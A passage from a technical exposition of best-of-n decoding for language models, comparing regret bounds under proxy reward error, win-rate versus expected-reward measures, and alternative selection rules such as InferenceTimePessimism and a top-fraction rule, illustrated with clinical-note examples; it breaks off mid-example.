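Best-of-$n$ picks the highest proxy reward among the draws, so by that measure it does at least as well as the imaginary decoder. The remaining loss comes from the gap between proxy and true reward, which the change of measure controls for both decoders. Choosing $M=n/\log(4/\varepsilon^2)$ gives, for every $n\ge2C\log(4/\varepsilon^2)$,

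$$\mathrm{Reg}\le\frac{C\log(4/\varepsilon^2)}{n}+\sqrt n\,\varepsilon+2\sqrt C\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon.$$

Only the first two terms depend on $n$. Without the constants, the bound is roughly

$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon^2)}{n}+\sqrt n\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term is the loss in true reward from drawing too few responses, and the second is the loss from over-optimisation. Their sum is smallest at $n=(2C\log(1/\varepsilon^2)/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, where it is about $1.9\,(C\varepsilon^2\log(1/\varepsilon^2))^{1/3}$. Ignoring the logarithm, the best bound therefore shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, so halving it requires a mean squared error about eight times smaller.

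For $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the rough bound has a minimum of 1.46, near $n=95$. Regret cannot exceed 1 on this scale, so the bound is uninformative at every $n$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the minimum is about 0.40, near $n=700$. The full bound, which includes every constant from the proof, has a minimum of 0.49.

### What no decoder can avoid

Part of this loss comes from the proxy and would affect any decoder. For example, suppose the reference model's possible notes fall into ten groups, each with total probability 0.1, and the proxy scores every note 0.5. If the true reward is 0.82 in one group and 0.5 in the other nine, the proxy's error is 0.1. The decoder has no information about which group is better, and at least one group must supply no more than a tenth of its output. If that is the better group, the regret against a comparator that draws only from it is at least 0.28, however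 many samples the decoder takes.

Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. For every decoder and every $C$ from 16 up to the largest coefficient that any policy has, there is a case with coverage coefficient at most $C$ in which the regret is at least

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}.$$

This limit is proportional to $\varepsilon$, whereas the guarantee for best-of-$n$ shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Another selection rule from the same paper, InferenceTimePessimism, matches the limit up to a constant factor.

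### The extra loss from best-of-n

Huang and colleagues also prove that the weaker rate reflects a limitation of best-of-$n$ itself. Their first lower bound shows that for any $n$ above a small constant, there are problems with good coverage on which its regret is of order $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors and the limits of the reward scale.

One of their constructions can be illustrated with clinical notes. Half of the reference model's notes are good, with true reward 1 and proxy reward 0.9. One note in 128 reads well but omits an allergy, so its true reward is 0.2 while its proxy reward is 1. The rest are useless and score 0 on both. The proxy's error is again 0.1, and $C$ is only 2 for a comparator that always returns a good note. A single draw has an expected true reward of 0.50. Best-of-8 raises this to 0.95, but it falls to 0.68 for best-of-64 and 0.20 for best-of-1000.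 From $n=125$ onwards, best-of-$n$ does worse than the reference model.

The second lower bound gives the $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ rate. Its construction uses a comparator that favours responses more strongly the rarer they are under the reference model. For example, for each $k$ up to 20, there is a set of responses that the comparator returns with probability $2^{-k}$ and the reference model with probability $3\cdot4^{-k}$. The comparator makes the remaining responses, which are rarer still, about a million times as likely as the reference model does. The average coverage coefficient is still only 7.7, because the comparator seldom returns the rarest responses.

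If only one of these sets is valuable, $n$ draws can miss a share of order $1/n$ of the comparator's reward. Errors in the proxy can lower the true reward by about $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$. The missed share is the larger loss until $n$ reaches $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, where both losses equal $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Beyond that, the loss from proxy errors is larger.

In both theorems, the hard problem may depend on $n$. The theorems therefore show that no choice of $n$ based only on $C$ and $\varepsilon$ achieves the better rate on every problem. They don't give a single prompt on which every $n$ does badly, and in the allergy example a small $n$ works well. A clinic that could find the right $n$ for each prompt might avoid much of the loss.

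### Uniform coverage and right-or-wrong tasks

Best-of-$n$ has a better guarantee if the comparator never raises any response's probability by a large factor. The uniform coverage coefficient $C_\infty$ is the largest value of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over all responses, and it is never smaller than $C$. With $M=C_\infty$, the imaginary decoder accepts every response at the correct relative rate, so its only flaw is that it may accept nothing. For $n\ge C_\infty$ the regret is then at most a constant times

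$$e^{-n/C_\infty}+\sqrt n\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term now falls exponentially, so about $C_\infty\log(1/\varepsilon)$ draws are enough. The guarantee becomes $\sqrt{C_\infty\varepsilon^2\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon$ apart from the logarithm.

The table compares the two bounds with hidden constants set to one. The last column applies the ten-group argument to each value of $\varepsilon$.

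| Proxy error $\varepsilon$ | Best $n$ if $C=10$ | Regret bound | Best $n$ if $C_\infty=10$ | Regret bound | Worst case for any decoder, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 | 1.46 | 22 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 0.03 | 280 | 0.75 | 37 | 0.21 | 0.085 |
| 0.01 | 698 | 0.40 | 49 | 0.077 | 0.028 |
| 0.001 | 4,242 | 0.098 | 75 | 0.0092 | 0.0028 |

The choice of bound can decide whether the theory supports selection. Suppose the true rewards of the clinic's notes are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A single draw averages 0.50, and a comparator that draws from the best tenth averages 0.95. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and every constant included, the average-coverage bound guarantees best-of-$n$ only 0.46, less than a single draw averages. But this comparator makes every note it returns ten times as likely, so $C_\infty$ is also 10, and the uniform-coverage bound guarantees about 0.80 from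 50 draws. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, with the constants included, even this bound on the shortfall exceeds 1, the full range of the rewards.

Tasks with right and wrong answers behave the same way. If the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, any policy that returns only correct answers is ideal. Of these policies, the reference model restricted to its correct answers has the smallest $C$. If the reference model is correct with probability $p$, the restriction makes each correct answer $1/p$ times as likely, so average and uniform coverage both equal $1/p$. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is why best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ performed about as well as their alternative in tests on maths and multiple-choice questions. They expect a larger difference when graders also assess the reasoning, as with mathematical proofs.

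Even when the true reward is simply right or wrong, best-of-$n$ can over-optimise, depending on the proxy. Suppose 10% of all answers are correct, and a pass/fail checker accepts these plus a further 1% of all answers that are wrong. If best-of-$n$ picks at random among accepted answers, its accuracy rises towards 91% as $n$ grows. A graded proxy with the same mean squared error could rank the wrong 1% just above the correct answers, and accuracy would then approach zero as $n$ grows.

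### Does true reward have a numerical scale?

Regret in expected true reward assumes that a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 matters as much as one from 0.2 to 0.1. This is reasonable for right-or-wrong tasks, or if physicians deduct a fixed number of points for each kind of mistake. It is harder to defend when people only say which of two notes they prefer. Developers then usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that people prefer one response to another equal the difference between the two responses' rewards. Even then, the preferences don't fully determine the reward scale, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change any predicted preference.

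Sriraman and Block object that squared error depends on the proxy's scale. This can be partly answered for best-of-$n$, which uses only the order of the scores. The theorem therefore applies to every strictly increasing transformation of the proxy, and the relevant $\varepsilon$ is the smallest error that any of them achieves. A reward model whose scores run from $-20$ to 20 can still have a small $\varepsilon$ if such a transformation brings its scores close to the true reward. This answer does not extend to decoders that use the size of the scores, and it still requires a numerical true reward.

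The theorem would not hold if squared error were replaced with an error measured purely by comparisons. Sriraman and Block prove that a low rate of disagreement about which of two responses is better does not guarantee low regret in expected reward.

### Is the error small where it matters?

Reward models learn from ordinary responses, so it is natural to assume that their average error on the reference model's output is small. This is harder to verify, because a few rare errors can dominate both $\varepsilon$ and the behaviour of best-of-$n$. Suppose the proxy badly overrates 1% of notes, and physicians check 300 notes chosen at random. There is a 5% chance that they find none of the overrated notes and estimate an error near zero when the actual value is 0.1. If they instead checked notes selected by best-of-100, they would find the problem almost immediately, since 63% of those notes would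 be bad.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue that Huang and colleagues' bound depends too heavily on $C$ and overlooks how the proxy scores are distributed. Their own regret bound subtracts the gain in proxy reward and adds a term for the decoder's distance from the reference model. They conclude that best-of-$n$ suits prompts where very high scores are rare, while more cautious selection suits prompts where many responses score close to the maximum. They call the second case heavy-tailed, although it is largely unrelated to the unbounded errors that Kwa and colleagues studied.

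The distribution of scores is useful because a developer can observe it without any true rewards, but it isn't enough to determine whether a large $n$ is safe. An increasing transformation of the scores can turn a light tail into a heavy one in this sense without changing which response best-of-$n$ returns. The bound of Hsu and colleagues is better suited to comparing selection rules than to guaranteeing quality. It contains $\sqrt{C-1}$ times the root mean square of the proxy scores. If $C=10$ and that root mean square is 0.5, this term is 1.5, while the gain it offsets is at most 1, so the bound on regret is at least 0.5 even for a perfect proxy.

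### From one prompt to many

Both $C$ and $\varepsilon$ vary from prompt to prompt, and a benchmark that reports only the average error can hide this variation. Suppose a proxy has a mean squared error of 0.01 over all the clinic's visits. If it is completely wrong about every note for 1% of visits and exact for the others, selection fails on 1% of visits at any $n$. If it instead badly overrates 1% of the notes for every visit, best-of-100 fails 63% of the time.

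Averaging the regret bound over prompts is valid, but a few difficult prompts can dominate the result. If $C$ is 2 on 99 prompts and 10,000 on one, the average $C$ is about 102. It is better to assume the maximum regret of 1 on the difficult prompt, which adds only 0.01 to the average bound, and apply the regret bound to the other 99.

The best number of draws also varies between prompts. At a given $\varepsilon$, a prompt whose coverage coefficient is 100 times as large needs about 22 times as many draws to minimise the bound. A clinic that uses one $n$ for all visits could over-optimise on routine notes and still draw too few responses for unusual ones.

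### Can a developer choose n?

The formula for the best $n$ requires $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which are unknown in practice. The proxy score can't be used to find the best $n$ instead, because the expected highest score never falls as $n$ grows. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* with three language models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. As $n$ grew, the selected answers' proxy scores rose, while their accuracy peaked and then fell.

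Their solution needs far fewer true rewards than one for every candidate. At the clinic, physicians would grade one note drawn from the reference model for each of, say, 1,000 visits. To estimate the quality of best-of-$n$, the method weights each grade by how many times as likely best-of-$n$ is to produce that note as the reference model is. If the note outscores a fraction $u$ of the reference model's notes and repeated draws are unlikely, the weight is about $nu^{n-1}$. The clinic can estimate this weight by generating and scoring more notes for the same visit, without knowing any note's probability. The full method also uses a fitted model of the true reward to reduce random error, and adds a correction in case that model is wrong.

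Schweisthal and colleagues propose two ways to choose $n$ from these estimates. The first picks the $n$ with the highest estimated true reward. The second, which is safer, picks the $n$ with the largest lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single draw, and uses $n=1$ if no bound is positive. As the number of graded prompts grows, the safer rule does no worse than the reference model, with high probability.

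Estimates for large $n$ are imprecise because only the few grades for top-ranked notes receive much weight. Without the fitted reward model, 1,000 grades provide about as much information as 121 equally weighted grades for best-of-16, and about as much as 20 for best-of-100. These figures come from dividing 1,000 by $n^2/(2n-1)$, the same factor that magnifies the proxy's error. The method also selects one $n$ for the average prompt, so the clinic would have to grade unusual visits separately to learn whether they need a different $n$.

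## Why best-of-n looks optimal when judged by win rate

Best-of-$n$ can miss the best achievable rate when judged by expected true reward, even with an ideal $n$. In a paper at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, Sriraman and Block instead judge a decoder by its win rate against the reference model, and they measure the proxy's error by how often it misranks a pair of responses. Under these two measures, best-of-$n$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This result is about true quality because the true reward decides each comparison. In the earlier win-rate formula, $n/(n+1)$, the score used to select the response also decided the comparison.

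### Pairwise error

For any reward $r$, let $\phi_r(y,y')$ be 1 if $y$ has the higher reward, 0 if $y'$ does, and $\frac12$ if they tie. A policy's win rate under $r$ and the proxy's pairwise error are then

$$W_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\phi_r(y,y')],\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{pw}}=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left|\phi_{\hat r}(y,y')-\phi_{r^*}(y,y')\right|.$$

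Regret is now the difference $W_{r^*}(\pi^*)-W_{r^*}(\hat\pi)$.

In the earlier allergy example, half of the reference model's notes are good, one in 128 omits an allergy but has the highest proxy reward, and the rest are useless. The proxy misranks a pair only when one note is good and the other omits an allergy. The pairwise error is therefore $2\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac1{128}$, or about 0.8%, while the root mean squared error is 0.1.

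Either kind of error can be large while the other is small. Rescaling the proxy can make its squared error large without changing its pairwise error. Sriraman and Block construct a proxy whose squared error is as small as one likes but whose pairwise error stays large, because most responses are almost equally good and tiny errors change their ranking. If 90% of the clinic's notes were nearly tied in this way, the pairwise error would be at least 20%, even though most of the misrankings would hardly matter to a physician.

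### The $\mathcal{E}_M$ divergence

The coverage coefficient $C$ from the squared-error bound can be enormous because of a few responses that the comparator rarely returns. Sriraman and Block replace it with the $\mathcal{E}_M$ divergence,

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{y}\max\left\{\pi^*(y)-M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),\;0\right\}.$$

The quantity $\mathcal{E}_M$ is the share of the comparator's output that a policy cannot reproduce if it can make no response more than $M$ times as likely as the reference model does. For example, a comparator might draw only from the best tenth of the clinic's notes and make each of those ten times as likely as the reference model does. A policy with a cap of 5 can devote at most half of its output to those notes, so $\mathcal{E}_5=0.5$. With a cap of 10 it can copy the comparator exactly, so $\mathcal{E}_{10}=0$.

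Suppose instead that 1% of the comparator's output is notes that it makes a million times as likely. This raises $C$ from 10 to about 10,000, but $\mathcal{E}_{10}$ only to 0.01. A win rate can change by at most the share of responses that change, so missing those notes can lower it by at most the same 0.01.

### The bound and its proof

For every $n$, Sriraman and Block prove that the regret of best-of-$n$ is at most a constant times

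$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})+\mathcal{E}_{M}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad M=\frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}.$$

The first term is the loss from over-optimisation, and the second is the loss from drawing too few responses. The squared-error bound also has a term for each of these losses.

The proof needs a way to switch between the true reward and the proxy as judge. If a policy makes no response more than $K$ times as likely as the reference model does, then

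$$|W_{r^*}(\pi)-W_{\hat r}(\pi)|\le\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\left|\phi_{r^*}-\phi_{\hat r}\right|\right]\le K\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}.$$

The proof also uses a capped comparator, the closest policy to $\pi^*$ that makes no response more than $M$ times as likely. It then goes from the comparator to best-of-$n$ in three steps:

- Replacing the comparator with its capped version costs at most $\mathcal{E}_M$ in win rate. Judging the capped version by the proxy instead of the true reward costs at most another $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$.
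- With the proxy as judge, best-of-$n$ again does at least as well as rejection sampling from the same $n$ draws. Rejection sampling reproduces the capped comparator unless it accepts none of the draws. That happens with probability at most $e^{-n/M}$ and costs at most half a win, so this step loses at most $\frac12e^{-n/M}$.
- Best-of-$n$ makes no response more than $n$ times as likely, so returning to the true reward as judge costs at most $n\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$.

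Adding these up gives a bound with every constant included, for any $M\ge1$:

$$W_{r^*}(\pi^*)-W_{r^*}(\pi^{(n)})\le\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+(M+n)\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\tfrac12e^{-n/M}.$$

Setting $M=n/\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})$ makes the last term $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}/2$ and gives the theorem. The logarithm multiplying $n\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ in the theorem is unnecessary, because $M<n$ whenever the pairwise error is below 37%.

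### What no decoder can beat

The matching lower bound covers every decoder that samples from the reference model and looks up proxy scores. For any pairwise error below one half, there is a case in which the regret is at least

$$\tfrac16\,\min_{M\ge1}\left\{M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right\}.$$

The theorem assumes that no single response has positive probability, which is a reasonable idealisation for long notes but not for one-word answers.

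The hard case uses a proxy that gives every note the same score. Suppose that 1% of the notes are valuable, the rest are worthless, and the comparator makes the valuable ones 20 times as likely. The pairwise error is just under 1%, because the proxy ties every pair, including those in which exactly one note is valuable. The decoder has no information about which notes are valuable, so for some choice of the valuable notes it returns one at most 2% of the time, compared with 20% for the comparator. Because every note is either valuable or worthless, the win-rate regret is half the difference between these probabilities, or at least nine percentage points.

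Sriraman and Block also show that the number of draws cannot be much smaller, even with a perfect proxy. If only the best tenth of notes has any value, a decoder scores half a win less than the comparator whenever its sample contains none of them. Keeping the regret below 0.05 therefore takes at least 22 draws.

### How accurate the proxy must be

The reference model's win rate against itself is 0.5, and no comparator's win rate can exceed 1, so the reference model's regret is at most 0.5. Once a bound for best-of-$n$ exceeds 0.5, it no longer shows that selection beats a single draw. With the theorem's constant set to one, the over-optimisation term passes 0.5 at $n=11$ for a pairwise error of 1%, and at $n=3$ for an error of 10%. In the inequality with explicit constants, with $M$ set as in the theorem, the terms other than $\mathcal{E}_M$ pass 0.5 later, at $n=41$ and $n=4$ for the same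 two errors.

The last three columns of the table apply the explicit inequality, with $M=10$, to the comparator that draws from the best tenth of notes and has a win rate of 95%.

| Pairwise error | $n$ at which $n\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})$ passes 0.5 | Best $n$ | Regret, at most | Win rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | none | no guarantee | no guarantee |
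| 3% | 5 | 5 | 0.75 | 20% |
| 1% | 11 | 16 | 0.36 | 59% |
| 0.3% | 29 | 28 | 0.14 | 81% |
| 0.1% | 73 | 39 | 0.06 | 89% |

So even against this convenient comparator, the guarantee improves on a single draw only if the proxy misranks no more than about one pair in a hundred. Reward models appear to be far less accurate than that. *DualEval* (2026) compared two of them with human choices on 891 pairs that had a clear winner. Agreement ranged from 57% for one model on coding to 88% for the other on maths. If the 12% to 43% of disagreements were pairwise errors, the over-optimisation term would pass 0.5 at $n=2$ in every case. These rates are only a rough guide, because one person's choice is a noisy measure of quality and the theorem concerns pairs drawn from a single reference model.

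Selection can work well even when the bound is uninformative. Suppose true reward and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The proxy then misranks 25% of pairs, yet best-of-16 has a true win rate of about 83%, and the rate keeps rising with $n$. The bound must also hold in the worst case, where the same number of misrankings all involve the responses with the highest proxy scores. Optimality here means that no other selection rule has a much better worst case, but the worst case can still be very bad for all of them.

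### Why the two results don't contradict each other

The win-rate and expected-reward bounds grow differently with $n$. The $\mathcal{E}_M$ divergence is at most $C/M$, so the win-rate bound is roughly $C/n+n\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, ignoring logarithms. At the best $n$, this is about $2\sqrt{C\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}$, and no decoder can improve on $\sqrt{C\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}$ by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Huang and colleagues give a limit of the same form for expected reward, $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, with mean squared error in place of pairwise error. But over-optimisation can lower expected reward by $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, which is larger than $n\varepsilon^2$ whenever $n\varepsilon^2$ is below 1, so best-of-$n$ does not reach the limit.

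According to Sriraman and Block, this happens because the hard cases for expected reward depend on rare responses with high true reward. Such responses greatly affect an average but barely affect a win rate. Suppose one note in a thousand is exceptional, with true reward 1, and all the others score between 0 and 0.1. Even with a perfect proxy, best-of-100 finds an exceptional note only 9.5% of the time. Relative to a comparator that always returns an exceptional note, its regret in expected reward is about 0.82. Its win rate is 99.0%, compared with 99.95% for the comparator, so its win-rate regret is about 0.01.

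Win-rate guarantees therefore don't carry over to expected reward. Sriraman and Block prove that for any decoder, regret in expected reward can be arbitrarily large while both the pairwise error and $\mathcal{E}_M$ are arbitrarily small. Their proof makes the regret large by letting the true rewards grow without limit. With $M=10$ and a pairwise error of 0.1%, the construction guarantees a loss of only 1% of the comparator's reward.

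However, a similar failure is possible on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the proxy correctly identifies the best tenth of notes but orders the notes within it at random. Half the notes in that group have true reward 1, the other half have about 0.1, and all notes outside the group have less. The pairwise error is only 0.5%. Best-of-50 nearly always returns a note from the group, but that note is equally likely to come from either half. Its regret against a comparator that returns only notes worth 1 is about 0.45 in expected reward and about 0.03 in win rate.

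On such a scale, a small $n$ limits how much the proxy's ranking errors can lower the expected reward. If there are no ties, the chance that the proxy misranks any pair among $n$ draws is at most $n(n-1)\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}/2$. If it misranks none, best-of-$n$ returns the same note as it would with a perfect proxy. For best-of-5 and a pairwise error of 0.5%, the loss in expected reward is therefore at most 0.05.

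### Win rate against another opponent

Public evaluations often compare a model's responses with those of a strong fixed opponent, such as GPT-4, rather than the reference model's. Sriraman and Block extend their theorem to any opponent that makes no response more than $L$ times as likely as the reference model does. This multiplies the over-optimisation term by $L$, because the opponent's responses may be concentrated on the pairs the proxy misranks.

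This factor soon makes the bound useless. If the opponent draws from the best tenth of the reference model's responses, $L$ is 10, and with a pairwise error of 1% the over-optimisation term exceeds 1 from $n=3$ onwards. For a separately trained opponent, $L$ could be far larger. If the opponent gives each token of one 500-token response a probability 5% higher than the reference model does, that response alone makes $L$ about 40 billion. Sriraman and Block leave open whether the factor is necessary.

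A developer can estimate the win rate instead of bounding it. Schweisthal and colleagues' method also works with logged preferences, where the natural opponent is whatever model produced the second response in each pair. It requires an estimate of how likely people are to prefer one response to another, but it doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model.

### When win rate is the right measure

For tasks with right and wrong answers, win-rate regret is exactly half the regret in expected reward, so both measures rank policies in the same order.

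The choice between win rate and expected reward matters when quality comes in degrees. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) defends win rate on the ground that preference data contain no other information. It proves that only a form of win rate both rises with the probability that people prefer the model's response and weights prompts and responses by how often they occur. But the result allows any increasing transformation of the preference probabilities, and under the Bradley–Terry model one such transformation gives expected reward. The theorem therefore rules out many other measures but doesn't favour plain win rate over expected reward when that model holds.

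Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm that sees only which response people prefer can always identify the best model. In their example, one model corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while another is slightly better on two other prompts, by 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons but is much worse overall.

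Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better response. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgments and reported that each took 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained only on which response won. The payments were hypothetical, so the amounts measure value imperfectly, but they evidently contain information that plain comparisons lack.

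This objection is weaker when the clinic only picks the best of several drafts for one visit. If the ranking is correct, the top draft is best on any scale. Strength of preference matters when the ranking may be wrong, because a larger $n$ then brings frequent small improvements but also occasional serious errors.

Suppose the notes and proxy scores in the allergy example stay the same, but physicians rank a note that omits an allergy below even a useless one. The true win rate of best-of-$n$ then peaks at 71% when $n=6$, where 4.6% of the notes omit an allergy, compared with 0.8% from the reference model. If a good note is worth 1, a useless one 0 and one with an omission $-100$, every $n$ above 1 lowers expected reward. The win rate is the same whether a note with an omission is worth $-1$ or $-100$, so the clinic would have to count omissions separately and decide how many it can accept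 before choosing $n$.

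## Selection rules that limit over-optimisation

Best-of-$n$ has a single setting, $n$. Raising it widens the search but also raises the limit on how much more likely an overrated response can become. Huang and colleagues attribute the method's poor rate in expected true reward to $n$ controlling both.

Most of the alternatives add a second setting, which fixes a target distribution in advance. The number of draws, $n$, then determines only how closely the decoder approximates that target. Theorists describe such rules as not getting worse as $n$ grows. The exact meaning of this claim differs from rule to rule, and none of the theorems guarantees that every extra draw improves the response.

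### InferenceTimePessimism

InferenceTimePessimism, from Huang and colleagues, replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty. Let $C_\pi$ be the average coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$. The target distribution maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)]-\frac{\beta}{2}(C_\pi-1).$$

This penalty suits squared error because the proxy's average error on a policy's responses is at most $\sqrt{C_\pi}\,\varepsilon$. Policies on which the proxy could be badly wrong therefore pay more. The solution is

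$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right\},$$

where the cut-off $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The weight on a response grows linearly with its score above the cut-off, whereas in the tilted distribution it grows exponentially.

The decoder approximates this target in three steps:

1. It draws and scores $n$ responses, then finds the cut-off $\hat\lambda$ at which the weights $\max\{(\hat r-\hat\lambda)/\beta,0\}$ average 1 over the sample. Sorting the scores makes this fast.
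2. It goes through a second batch of $n$ responses and accepts each with probability $\max\{\hat r-\hat\lambda,0\}/(R_{\max}-\hat\lambda)$. It returns the first response it accepts.
3. If it accepts none of them, it returns one more draw from the reference model.

The regret bound for the exact target $\hat\pi$ has a short proof. Write $C$ for the comparator's coefficient and $\hat C$ for the target's. Switching from true to proxy reward costs at most $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ on the comparator, and switching back costs at most $\sqrt{\hat C}\,\varepsilon$ on the target. Between the two switches, the comparator's proxy reward can exceed the target's by at most the difference in their penalties. Hence

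$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)\le\sqrt C\,\varepsilon+\frac\beta2(C-\hat C)+\sqrt{\hat C}\,\varepsilon\le\sqrt C\,\varepsilon+\frac{\beta C}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

The last step uses $\sqrt{\hat C}\,\varepsilon\le\beta\hat C/2+\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, so the penalty offsets $\hat C$ however large $\hat C$ is. Setting $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$ gives a regret of at most $2\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$, which is within a factor of eight of the limit that applies to every decoder. For $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 0.063, compared with 0.49 for best-of-$n$ with all constants included. For the same $C$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is 0.63, too large to be of much use.

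The actual decoder achieves the same bound up to an unspecified constant if $n$ is at least a constant times

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}\log\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

With that constant set to one, $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ require about 4,700 draws per batch, whereas the best-of-$n$ bound is smallest near $n=700$. Some of these extra draws are unavoidable, because Huang and colleagues prove that any decoder needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ draws to reach the optimal rate, ignoring logarithms.

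### The cost of exact KL regularisation

Rejection sampling can also produce the tilted distribution exactly, by accepting each response with probability $e^{(\hat r-R_{\max})/\beta}$. This takes $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}/Z$ draws on average, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses. If $R_{\max}=1$, $\beta=0.1$ and nearly every response scores close to zero, this is about 22,000 draws. The chi-squared weights never exceed $1+R_{\max}/\beta$, so InferenceTimePessimism needs about 10 draws in the same case, up to logarithmic factors.

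Exact KL sampling needs exponentially many draws only in the worst case. If the scores are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, $Z$ is about 2,200 and exact KL sampling also takes about 10 draws. The comparison is also loose because the same $\beta$ steers with different strength under the two penalties.

In the earlier example, one output in a thousand is bad but outscores all the good ones. At $\beta=0.1$, the chi-squared target returns a bad output 1.1% of the time, compared with about 96% for the tilted distribution.

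Huang and colleagues use "scaling-monotonic" to describe their theorem's guarantee that, for a fixed $\beta$, the same regret bound holds for every sufficiently large $n$. Performance can still decline towards the guaranteed level if it starts above it. In the previous example, a single draw from the reference model is bad only 0.1% of the time, so true reward falls as $n$ grows and the decoder approaches its target.

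In the allergy example, the floor is very useful. With $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C\approx0.07$, expected true reward approaches 0.98 as $n$ grows, while best-of-1000 scores 0.20.

The best $\beta$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which are both unknown. A value three times too large or too small raises the bound for the exact target by about a third. A similar error in $n$ raises the best-of-$n$ bound by about as much, at least for $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. The practical advantage is therefore that a developer can use spare compute for more draws without weakening the guarantee, though $\beta$ still needs tuning.

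### The top-fraction rule

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule for win rate. The decoder draws $n$ responses and returns one at random from the $k=\lceil n/M\rceil$ with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. For $n\le M$, the rule is best-of-$n$. For larger $n$, it approximates a random draw from the highest-scoring $1/M$ of the reference model's responses.

The rule comes from an objective that penalises a policy by $R_{\max}$ times its $\mathcal{E}_M$ divergence, which is the total probability it places above a cap of $M$ times the reference probability. With this penalty, exceeding the cap never improves the objective. The best policy under the cap gives the highest-scoring responses $M$ times their reference probability until the total reaches one. The finite-sample rule also respects the cap at every $n$.

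Suppose the proxy itself judges each comparison. The rule's win rate against the reference model is then exactly

$$1-\frac{k+1}{2(n+1)},$$

which is at most $1/(n+1)$ below the best possible under the cap. Combining this with the earlier steps for switching between true and proxy reward gives

$$W_{r^*}(\pi^*)-W_{r^*}(\hat\pi_M)\le\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+2M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\frac1{n+1}.$$

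The term for the proxy's misrankings stays fixed as $n$ grows in this bound, whereas it increases in the best-of-$n$ bound. For the comparator that draws from the best tenth of notes, with a pairwise error of 1% and $M=10$, the guaranteed true win rate approaches 75% as $n$ grows, compared with at most 59% under the earlier best-of-$n$ bound.

For this rule, "does not get worse" means that the bound never rises as $n$ increases. Actual performance can still dip. With $M=10$, going from 10 to 11 draws raises $k$ from 1 to 2, and the win rate by the proxy's own ranking drops from 90.9% to 87.5% before later climbing towards 95%. Against an opponent other than the reference model, the last term becomes of order $\sqrt{M/n}$, which for $M=10$ falls below 0.05 only after 4,000 draws.

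The best $M$ balances $\mathcal{E}_M$ against $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, so the developer needs to know the comparator's coverage and the pairwise error to choose it. A poor choice can greatly reduce the true reward. As $n$ grows in the allergy example, $M=2$ gives an expected true reward of 0.99, but $M=128$ gives 0.20 because it selects only notes that omit an allergy.

The rule also limits regret in expected true reward, which is at most $\mathcal{E}_M+2\sqrt M\,\varepsilon$ with unlimited draws and rewards between 0 and 1. If the comparator never raises a response's probability by more than a factor of $M$, the first term is zero and the bound has the optimal dependence on $\varepsilon$. For comparators that concentrate on very rare responses, the bound gives only the slower $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ rate.

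### When chi-squared regularisation does worse

Sriraman and Block construct cases in which InferenceTimePessimism's target has many times the win-rate regret of the top-fraction rule, even with the best $\beta$. Suppose 90% of notes are ordinary, 9.9% are excellent and 0.1% contain a dangerous error. The proxy scores them 0, 0.1 and 1, but physicians rank the dangerous notes last. The pairwise error is only 0.2%.

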